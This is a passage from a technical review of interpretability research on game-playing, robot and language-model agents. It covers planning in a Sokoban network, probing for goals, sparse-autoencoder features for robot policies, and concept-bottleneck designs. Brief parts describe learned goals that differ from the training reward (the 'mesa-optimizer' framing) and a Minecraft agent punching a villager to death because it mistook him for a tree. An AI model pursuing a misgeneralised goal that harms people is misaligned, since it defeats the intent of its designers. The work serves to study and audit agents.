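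To test this classification, they repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting the network recalculate these channels from the current screen. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

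The connections between channels then show how a route develops:

1. The first connections activate path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. At each tick, other connections extend these short segments, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Going straight has larger weights than turning, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. These stop a route from growing into them, and can also spread back along the route and erase it, which lets another one develop.
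4. If routes in different directions compete at the same square, each weakens the others until the strongest remains.

The researchers tested the last step in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both routes stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two directions. They also used the second step to make the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 was enough to keep the longer routes stable.

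The paper argues that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation", because they gave some weight to channels that merely vary with the plan. The evidence is much stronger for agent moves than for box moves. Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

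### What remains in dispute about the Sokoban agent

All three papers conclude that the network stores future box moves, that these stored moves affect what the agent does, and that the plan improves with more computation. Bush and colleagues studied a separately trained network, and the 2025 paper found the same mechanisms in four more. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a single training run. However, the research groups were not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers.

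The results for agent movement seem to conflict. Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in at least 90% of their Agent-Shortcut trials, whereas the edits in the 2024 paper changed its next action in only 7.1% of cases on average. But the tests were very different. Bush and colleagues blocked a whole path in levels where the only choice was which way to walk, while the 2024 paper edited single squares in hard levels. The 2025 paper adds that the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The agent probably follows these channels when walking between boxes and the box plan when pushing one.

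There is less agreement about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues say that its method resembles searching from both ends at once. The 2025 paper describes two competing routes and a way of choosing between them, which the 2024 paper had not found. But the choice doesn't depend on predicted reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, yet the path activations are no weaker for longer routes. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it reaches the box first. Whether this counts as evaluating plans depends on how strictly we define evaluation.

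The 2025 paper goes further and presents the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. It treats the path activations as a learned measure of value that differs slightly from the training reward. Someone describing the policy has strong support for saying that the network has planned a route for a particular box to a particular target, but the mechanism doesn't show that the network compares its options and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

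The hardest part of repeating this work may be choosing what to probe for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of language models the trained Sokoban agent and asked them to find out, without web access, whether it plans. They divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and the teams recovered an average of 8.33 of them, or 75.8%. The teams did better on probing than on interventions, and did not discover that the agent plans from both ends. Other AI research systems recovered only 6.1% to 19.2%, and judging by their records, they chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on. The 2025 paper by Bush and colleagues may have been in the models' training data, and Chung is an author of both papers.

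### Searching for a goal inside the network

A Sokoban plan shows how the agent will get boxes to targets, but the goal never changes. If a network stored its current goal separately, people could read that goal directly and might even replace it. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to do this in Craftax, the gathering and crafting game, where an agent has many possible subgoals. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps.

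The author trained linear probes to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. These probes were highly accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked much better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. The author then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to perform as well as the retrained copy on the new task.

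The author concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that people can partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could direct toward a new goal. On this view, extra training on gathering coal mostly strengthens existing habits that help with that task. Different weights went with different goals, so there seemed to be no common set of goal weights.

The author takes the probe result to mean that the activations contain no more information about goals than the observation does, and so that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The first claim may well be true of these labels, but the second doesn't follow just from the two probes performing equally well. If the screen already reveals the likely goal, both probes will succeed whether or not the network also stores the goal. A better test would use screens that are compatible with different goals. The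 weight transfer shows that a small change can give the agent a new preference, but not that those weights encoded a goal before the extra training, and the author calls the evidence on this point inconclusive.

Earlier attempts had mixed results. According to *Searching for Goals*, Mini and colleagues found in 2023 that a maze-solving agent represented a feature only imperfectly related to the intended goal. Changing that representation altered the agent's behaviour. In this case, activations helped to explain an agent that had learned the wrong goal.

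Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from weights instead. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers succeeded. They argue that very different weights can achieve the same goal, so there may be no common pattern to find. This is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, but a smaller one for the Sokoban studies, which trained new probes for each network and read its activations during play. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with a language-model agent. It uses probes to read the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead, then checks whether its actions make sense given both.

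### Chess concepts with and without names

Researchers were probing game-playing networks for human concepts before the Sokoban work. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that they could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from its activations. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

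That study mostly looked for concepts people already had, so it could not find anything for which players have no word. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts. They assumed that each one corresponds to a direction v in the activations, and searched for the vector that minimises

‖v‖₁ = Σ |vᵢ|,

subject to constraints that tie it to the concept. Minimising this sum makes most of the entries zero, which keeps the concept simple. The method can find concepts that motivate a sequence of moves, because it also uses the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero explores before it moves. It would miss any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction.

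The researchers then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games. It counted as teachable if it helped another AI agent that hadn't already learned it to solve a related task. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn on the kingside with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

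Four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would play, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. According to the researchers, the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

Unusually, the players learn the concept from examples rather than from a name or definition. This could help people predict a policy they have no words for, although the four players were among the few people in the world skilled enough to generalise from such positions. With so few participants and a before-and-after comparison, some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play rather than from learning the particular concepts.

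## Finding subgoals and task concepts in transformer agents

The Sokoban network has a set of activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for its plan. Most sequence-model agents are transformers, whose activations aren't arranged by location in the environment. To find a subgoal in a transformer, researchers have to work out which layers hold it and in what form.

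### How a transformer carries information

A transformer turns each item of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers. For an agent, a token might be one observation, a patch of a camera image or a word of an instruction. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. If e(t, l) is the list for token t after layer l,

e(t, l) = e(t, l − 1) + fₗ(e(1, l − 1), …, e(t, l − 1)).

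The function fₗ is what layer l has learned to compute. It includes attention, which copies information from earlier tokens and so lets the agent use its history. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so a subgoal that one layer writes there can remain available to later layers. An edit to the stream also affects every layer after it. After the last layer, the network converts the stream's final value into probabilities for the next action.

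### Reading a subgoal and switching it on

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to imitate agents moving around a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. Each task was to visit certain colours in order, and stepping on the wrong colour ended the run. The colours came in four fixed pairs, and the researchers count each pair as one subgoal. The training tasks had three pairs each, and the training data contained the agents' observations and actions but not their goals.

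They then trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from the residual stream. Accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. One reason accuracy wasn't higher is that an agent's first steps often fit several subgoals, and the probes became more confident in the right one as the agent got further. The subgoal stayed readable up to the last layer, though accuracy dropped near the output in the models trained longest.

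To switch a subgoal on, the researchers gave each one a controller, a matrix U that changes the stream at one chosen layer:

e ← e + U e.

They kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained each U until the network predicted the actions of an agent with that subgoal. They then tested the controllers on a task with six pairs, ordered so that no pair followed one it had followed in training. The network had a high success rate on this task when the researchers activated the right controllers in the right order. The same approach worked for a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, using a state-space model instead of a transformer.

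The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the probes could read the subgoal from the middle to the last layer. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a movement, so an edit near the output comes too late. The best layer for reading a concept may therefore be a poor place to change it, and a failed intervention at the last layer is weak evidence that the agent does not use the concept.

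These controllers could learn any change to the stream that produced the right behaviour, whereas the Sokoban interventions added the probes' own vectors to the activations. The result shows that the network can pursue each subgoal and that a simple edit can select one, but the edit may not act on the same activations that the probes use.

### Dividing runs into subgoals without labels

The controllers relied on the researchers' labels for each subgoal. To do without them, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, a metacontroller, to produce the controllers itself. It turns a short code zₜ into a controller and updates the code at each step:

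zₜ = βₜ · z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) · zₜ₋₁.

Here z̃ₜ is a newly proposed code. A βₜ near 0 keeps the old controller, and a βₜ near 1 replaces it with the new one. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole run, including future steps, and learns to improve predictions of the agent's actions. A penalty limits how much information the codes carry about the run.

In the trained metacontroller, βₜ was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the metacontroller switched controllers when the subgoal changed. Like the skill-discovery method HiSD, it can therefore divide unlabelled recordings into tasks. It does so by finding the points where a different controller would help predict the agent's actions. This worked only for some strengths of the penalty and only if the original network's weights stayed fixed. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once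 at the start and never again.

The evidence for giving the codes names is weaker. The researchers collected codes that were active when the four-legged robot reached a given colour, then reused them in other layouts. Activating a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. For a move between two colours that never followed each other in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the robot goes, but a prediction that it will now go to blue would still be wrong most of the time.

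### Judging an agent by its own map

Associations that a language model learns from its training text can affect its goals when it acts as an agent in a simple game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model receives a complete text map of a maze, with one token per square, and reasons in writing before each move. The mazes range in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and in density from no walls to dense walls.

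The researchers first compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones. The agent made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent doesn't depend on a familiar layout.

Keys had a stronger influence. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. "It fetches the key in order to open the door" describes the first set of runs well, but the later runs suggest that keys also attract the agent for other reasons. The researchers suspect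 the cause is an association between keys and progress in games.

They then tried to reconstruct the maze from the agent's activations. A probe received activations from the end of the prompt, along with the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. In 11 × 11 mazes, a small neural network did this with about 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps often marked several squares around the true position as the goal, and they showed walls poorly. Even so, the squares the probe rated most likely to hold the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the correct ones.

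A move can be wrong in the real maze but sensible if the agent has misjudged where the goal is. The researchers therefore calculated the best moves on each decoded map and judged the agent against those as well:

| Maze size | Best move in the real maze | Best move on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
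| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been right if its decoded map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. An evaluation based only on behaviour would count all these moves against the agent.

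However, the real maze predicts the agent's moves better than the decoded map at every size. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurry map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real maze did, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as correct. Even a randomly distorted map would make some mistakes look correct, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The 57.9% should therefore be compared with the share of mistakes that a random map would explain.

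It is also uncertain whether the agent acts on this map. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's choices only when they edited all layers at once, either at the maze tokens or just before the action. Editing one layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect on its choices.

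The activations also contained part of a plan. A decoder that predicted ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. It rarely got a long sequence right, but before the reasoning it predicted all of the first five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning, so the activations may shift from describing the maze to choosing the next move.

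### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find a concept only if someone thinks to look for it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features from the activations, which people then try to name. It addresses superposition, in which a layer represents more quantities than it has activations, so each activation mixes several of them.

In the form that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe, the autoencoder turns a list of activations h into feature values z and then rebuilds the list:

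z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and W, b and c are also learned. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Suppose the key agent had only two activations, with values (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder had three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features could rebuild the activations with values of 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. The third could do it alone with a value of 2, so using only that feature gives a lower penalty. If that feature is active whenever the agent is carrying the key, someone might name it "carrying the key".

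Some autoencoders control the number of active features directly. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) keep only the largest feature values in each training batch, an average of 64 per list of activations, and set the others to zero.

The experiments used two vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed values. π0.5 has a vision-language part and a separate "action expert" that produces continuous movements. Both performed household tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulation with four sets of ten tasks.

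A small reconstruction error can still ruin a policy. At OpenVLA's layer 24, the autoencoder accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the activations, but using its reconstruction in place of the real activations cut the robot's success rate from 68.0% to 0.2%. Small errors can change which of the 256 values OpenVLA chooses, and the mistakes build up until the robot stalls. π0.5 kept a success rate of at least 95% in the same test. To avoid this problem when they edit a set of features S, Jin and colleagues add only the intended change to the original activations:

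h′ = h + (α − 1) Σ zᵢ dᵢ, summed over the features in S.

Setting α to 0 removes the features, and setting it above 1 strengthens them. Scaling has no effect on an inactive feature, so to force one on, researchers "clamp" it, or hold it at a fixed high value.

### Matching features to events and task phases

Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at important moments. A program first reduced the path of the robot's gripper to a few keyframes, chosen so that straight lines between them stayed close to the real path. It then grouped keyframes from the same task by their images, the robot's position and gripper, and how far the task had progressed, and scored each feature on whether its activity jumped, dropped or briefly spiked around these moments. A vision-language model labelled OpenVLA's groups with phases such as "approach" and "release", but these labels didn't affect the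 scores.

This method can pick out features without anyone watching hundreds of videos, but it misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping. A feature that spikes when the robot releases a bowl may also respond to the gripper opening, the bowl touching the plate or the arm slowing down. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what individual features mean.

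Ahmed and colleagues instead start with a fixed list of concepts. Some concern the present, such as "bowl grasped", and others concern the next action, such as "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept only if it detects that concept with high precision and enough recall. They keep the name only if the feature passes the same test on new episodes.

For example, if a feature of the key agent is active at 200 steps and the key is in view at 190 of them, "key in view" has a precision of 95%. If the key is in view at 1,000 steps in total, the recall is 19%. But "red object in view" would get the same scores in the agent's usual levels.

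### What steering changed

Jin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured how often the robot still succeeded. They did this for the features that best matched events and, for comparison, for features active around events, features active throughout a task, and random features. The ranges for π0.5 cover four layers.

| Where they removed the feature | No change | Matches events | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
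|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 95–97% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0% | 0% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, features selected by matching them to events mattered more than features selected only for being very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature stopped the robot from working, so the results provide little evidence about which events the features represent.

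Gentler edits were more informative. Strengthening one action-expert feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and strengthening another in a different task raised it by 7.2 cm. The robot succeeded in all 50 of these trials. The first feature came from the random sample, so the event scores were not used to find it.

Clamping can control simple movements more reliably. Ahmed and colleagues clamped OpenVLA features whose names described a movement, such as "arm going down next". For 12 of 14 such movements, clamping raised the share of steps in which the robot made the named movement from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping random features with equal strength did not steer the arm. This is good evidence that the policy acts through these features, though moving in one direction is much simpler than a task such as putting a bowl on a plate.

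Removing a feature is a less reliable test. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied five vision-language-action models and found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations. They think several features often carry the same concept, so the others can compensate when one is removed.

Some concepts may also need more than one direction. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary autoencoder can split a continuous quantity, such as the gripper's position, into many features that each cover a small range. It instead groups three numbers into a single feature, which can represent a position in space. The researchers tested both kinds by trying to redirect a robot's reach from the object in its instruction to another one. At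 the layer where they edited the word for the object, this took an average of 2.15 grouped features or 3.50 ordinary ones, and both worked about equally well. The grouped features contained more numbers in total, however (about 6.5 compared with 3.5). At the layer where they edited the image, ordinary features reproduced 97.3% of the effect of replacing the activations outright, compared with 84.6% for grouped ones.

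To test a feature for recovering from failure, the same paper traces it back to the training data. Excluding fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens removed the behaviour, which ties the feature's label to something the robot learned from particular examples.

### Do features generalise across tasks?

According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) found that most features in these policies are memorised, meaning they respond only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Swann's group classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the method, which averaged all the tokens of an image and instruction before training the autoencoder and relied on people to name features from examples. When they trained on each token separately, they found many features whose names still applied in new starting positions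 and in a new task. They found none among single neurons or random directions in the same policy.

Jin and colleagues' results also suggest that tasks share features. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, removing a feature selected for one task hurt other tasks about as much as it hurt that one. This sharing helps explain these policies' general skills, but it makes a name like "the feature for releasing the bowl" doubtful.

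Part of the disagreement is about what "general" means. Swann and colleagues judged it by patterns of activity, Ahmed and colleagues by whether a name stays accurate, and Jin and colleagues by whether removing a feature affects other tasks. The effect of averaging also varies between models. Grant and colleagues found that replacing a separate reconstruction for each token with an averaged one cut π0.5's success rate from 81% to 3%, hardly changed SmolVLA's (67% and 66%), and raised X-VLA's from 51% to 80%. These tests measure how well the robot works, so they don't directly measure how many features are general.

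### An object or a place?

A feature that is active when a robot reaches for a cup might represent the cup or the cup's usual location. Grant and colleagues argue that steering single features can't distinguish the two, because objects and locations are correlated in the training data. Instead, they recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert during one task and inserted them when the robot was shown a different scene and given a different instruction.

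The robot's movements followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time, excluding steps where the two tasks' movements were too similar to tell apart. The figure was also above 96% for OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. A figure of 50% would mean that the movements resembled each task equally often. In a test with a real robot arm running π0.5, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, even when that spot was empty or held a different block.

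Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores "coordinate-bound motor programs" instead of a concept of the task. This conclusion fits other evidence that these robots fail when an object's position changes slightly. But they overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every step. Activations so close to the output may contain little more than the movements themselves, and replaying recorded movements would take the arm to the old position whatever the earlier layers represent. Without the inserted activations, the real arm went to the object in its new position.

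The same study shows that an instruction can be present in a model's activations but have little influence on its behavior. A linear probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model. But without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time on a set of tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, compared with 12% on tasks where the same scene allows several goals. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 trials. The explanation "it is following the instruction" can therefore fit a successful run and still be wrong about why the robot acted.

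### Using features to detect failures

Ahmed and colleagues built an alarm from their named features. For each one, it tracks whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over three time periods, and how often it switches on and off. The alarm multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score, so people can see exactly how much each feature contributed.

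On π0.5, the alarm reached an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run would score higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 99% of the time. An alarm using the original activations reached 0.988, so the features barely improved AUROC, but they halved the number of false alarms. Their main advantage is that they help explain failures. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, the feature for "gripper closing next" may be active while "gripper near the bowl" is not. Ahmed and colleagues would report this as a decision to close too early, whereas a video alone couldn't rule out that the policy had misjudged the bowl's position.

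This explanation is a hypothesis that needs testing. The alarm was trained on the parts of failed runs where the robot had already dropped the object or fallen behind successful runs, so an active feature may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The clamping tests show that some features can change the robot's movements, but they don't show that those features caused a particular failure.

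### The villager under the leaves

An earlier case from Minecraft shows how a familiar task label can hide a serious mistake. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studies VPT, a transformer-based agent with 250 million weights, trained on 70,000 hours of human play and then by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. The agent usually starts a game by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs.

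The researchers suspected that VPT recognised trees by superficial cues, so they placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and held him in place with invisible barriers. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched him to death, which takes about 20 punches. The researchers conclude that it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. The set-up was contrived, and villagers who could move usually ran away before the agent did much harm. Still, someone who knew only that the agent "chops trees" would not have expected this behaviour.

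VPT also shows that a few recordings can be misleading. When researchers gave it enough logs to make a crafting table, it threw them away and went to chop more trees. The researchers saw this on the first try, but then had to run over 500 episodes to see it again.

Jucys and colleagues also asked how VPT keeps track of its current subtask. Making a diamond pickaxe takes it 3 to 10 minutes, but its memory covers only the last 6.4 seconds. It attends mostly to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier ones, such as the moment when it breaks a block of stone. Jucys and colleagues suggest that the agent uses these earlier frames to identify which stage it has reached, but they call this speculative.

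In 2026, *MultiSTEVE-1s* tested whether findings about VPT hold across training runs. The researchers trained 140 versions of VPT to follow instructions, using the same settings but varying the randomness in training. The agents were about equally good at ordinary tasks, but in one test, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Agents whose training runs differed only by the smallest possible change to one starting weight behaved almost as differently from one another as agents from runs that used different randomness for both weight initialisation and data.

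The internal findings were more stable. Several of VPT's attention heads, the separate parts of its attention layers, kept their known roles after the extra training, but the strength of their attention to the same important frame varied a lot. But all 140 agents started from the same trained VPT, so they may have inherited these roles. The heads of an agent trained from scratch could have different roles.

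## Training agents to act through named concepts

The methods so far fit a description to a finished policy. If people can still train the agent, they can instead build the vocabulary into it, so that the agent computes the values of named concepts and chooses its action from those values. Raman and colleagues used this design, called a concept bottleneck, to test their choice of concepts.

### Two stages and one loss

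The first stage, g, turns an observation o into concept values ĉ. The second stage, f, turns those values into action probabilities:

ĉ = g(o), π(a | o) = f(a | ĉ).

For the key agent, g might output "has the key: 0" and "key is to the left: 1", and f would then choose "left".

Training requires the true value of each concept at each step, which a simulator can often supply. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the combined loss in a simple form:

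L = L_RL + λ · Σᵢ Lᵢ(cᵢ, ĉᵢ).

L_RL is the usual reward-based loss, and Lᵢ measures the error in concept i. The weight λ sets how much the concepts' accuracy matters relative to reward. If λ were zero, the network could store anything in the slot labelled "has the key".

Many designs add a bypass, a set of unlabelled numbers r(o) that also goes to the second stage, so the policy becomes f(a | ĉ, r(o)). The agent can then use information that the concepts leave out.

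### Correcting concepts in a game of tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both designs in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, defenders protect a goal from an equal number of attackers, and agents can remove opponents by tagging them at close range. The researchers trained only the defenders, while the attackers swept left, swept right or moved at random.

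One model chose its actions using only five concepts: whether an attacker was in range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and the angle and distance to each attacker. Another used the first three concepts and a bypass around them. The researchers measured how often the defenders won, then repeated the games with a program that corrected any wrong concept values at every step.

| Game | Concepts only | Concepts only, corrected | With bypass | With bypass, corrected | No concepts |
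|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% | 19% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% | 16% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% | 31% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% | 35% |

In simulation, the concepts-only model easily beat the ordinary network, but the researchers had designed the five concepts to contain everything a defender needs, and the ordinary network was a weak baseline. On the real robots, the ordinary network drove in circles, tagging constantly, and still won more often than either uncorrected concept model.

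The concepts-only model had trained only in simulation, and its first stage mostly failed on the real robots. It misidentified the attackers' strategy 53% of the time and the attacker to pursue 92% of the time. Correcting these concept values raised the win rate to 95%, so the second stage must still have worked. The wrong values could still be the true reason for the robots' moves, even though they described the game inaccurately.

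Correcting only some of the concepts had odd effects:

| Concepts corrected (2 against 2) | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, strategy, target | 84% | 20% |
| Angle, distance | 78% | 80% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All | 84% | 95% |

On the real robots, correcting range and target as well as angle and distance lowered the win rate from 80% to 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra corrections, which made the model's predictions of strategy less accurate. They also observed more collisions when they corrected only angle and distance, and these collisions made opponents easier to tag. Mixing corrected and wrong values may also have given the second stage combinations that it never received in training. But each condition had only 20 games, so the difference between 16 and 12 wins could easily be chance. The rise from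 25% to 95% was the only statistically significant improvement from correction.

The model with a bypass went from two wins in 20 to none. The researchers suspect that moving to real robots distorted the information in the bypass, which nobody could correct because the numbers there don't correspond to named concepts.

They also forced individual concepts to chosen values. Setting the strategy to "left" or "right" made the defenders move to that side, and setting "in range" to true made them tag far more often. These concepts therefore influenced behaviour roughly as their names suggest.

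### What the design guarantees

If the second stage of such an agent receives only the concept values, those values determine the agent's choices by construction, and no intervention is needed to prove it. This doesn't guarantee that the values match their names. For example, if the key agent's first stage finds the red object, its "position of the key" will be right in every training level but wrong when the key is blue and a ball is red. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites evidence from Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) that even accurate concept predictors may rely on features unrelated to the concept.

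The guarantee can also hold when the concepts explain nothing. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, sorted Go positions on a seven-by-seven board into 64 unnamed clusters and trained policies that receive only the cluster's number. Changing the number changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, though some effect was expected because the policy has no other input. One agent, trained to imitate a standard Go program, put every position it met during play into the same cluster, so the cluster number determined every move but gave a reader no information about the board. The agent won 98% of its games against that program by following one fixed strategy.

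This also makes it less impressive that the best agent in the study won about as often with the bottleneck (99.1%) as without it (98.5%). In the Atari game Breakout, the same design played no better than random.

### Leakage through concept values

Concept values are often decimals, which can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose the key agent outputs 0.97 for "has the key" when the exit is to the left and 0.99 when it is to the right. A reader would see "has the key" both times, but the second stage could use the difference to choose a direction. Training can encourage this, because the extra information increases the reward and hardly affects the concept loss.

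Researchers define this leakage using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's value and Y the correct output. There is leakage about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

If the exit is equally likely to be on either side whether or not the agent has the key, the true value of "has the key" carries 0 bits about the direction, while the leaky value carries 1 bit. A concept's value can also leak information about another concept, which then replaces Y in the formula.

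*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy for leakage, which is to round each concept's value to 0 or 1 before the second stage. Leakage is hard to notice because it need not hurt performance. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by predicting the answer from only the concepts that should be least informative. If the network's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, they contain extra information.

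### Bypasses that replace the concepts

A bypass can duplicate the concepts, so the second stage can work without them. Leakage scores may not reveal this. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored almost zero for leakage because it made its predictions from the image instead of its concepts.

A better test is to give the second stage the wrong concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, did this with image classifiers, including one that identifies 200 species of bird. They gave the second stage either the image's correct concepts or those of another image, and separately put random information in the bypass. The table shows the bird classifier's accuracy.

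| Design | No change | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Random bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Plain bypass | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Whitened bypass | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Bypass with low mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Whitening removes linear correlations between the bypass and the concepts. It seems to work as well as minimising mutual information when the model is given the correct concepts. But the whitened model is still right 60% of the time when given another image's concepts, so it must get much of its information from the bypass. The tag study also used whitening, so its bypass may have duplicated some of its concepts.

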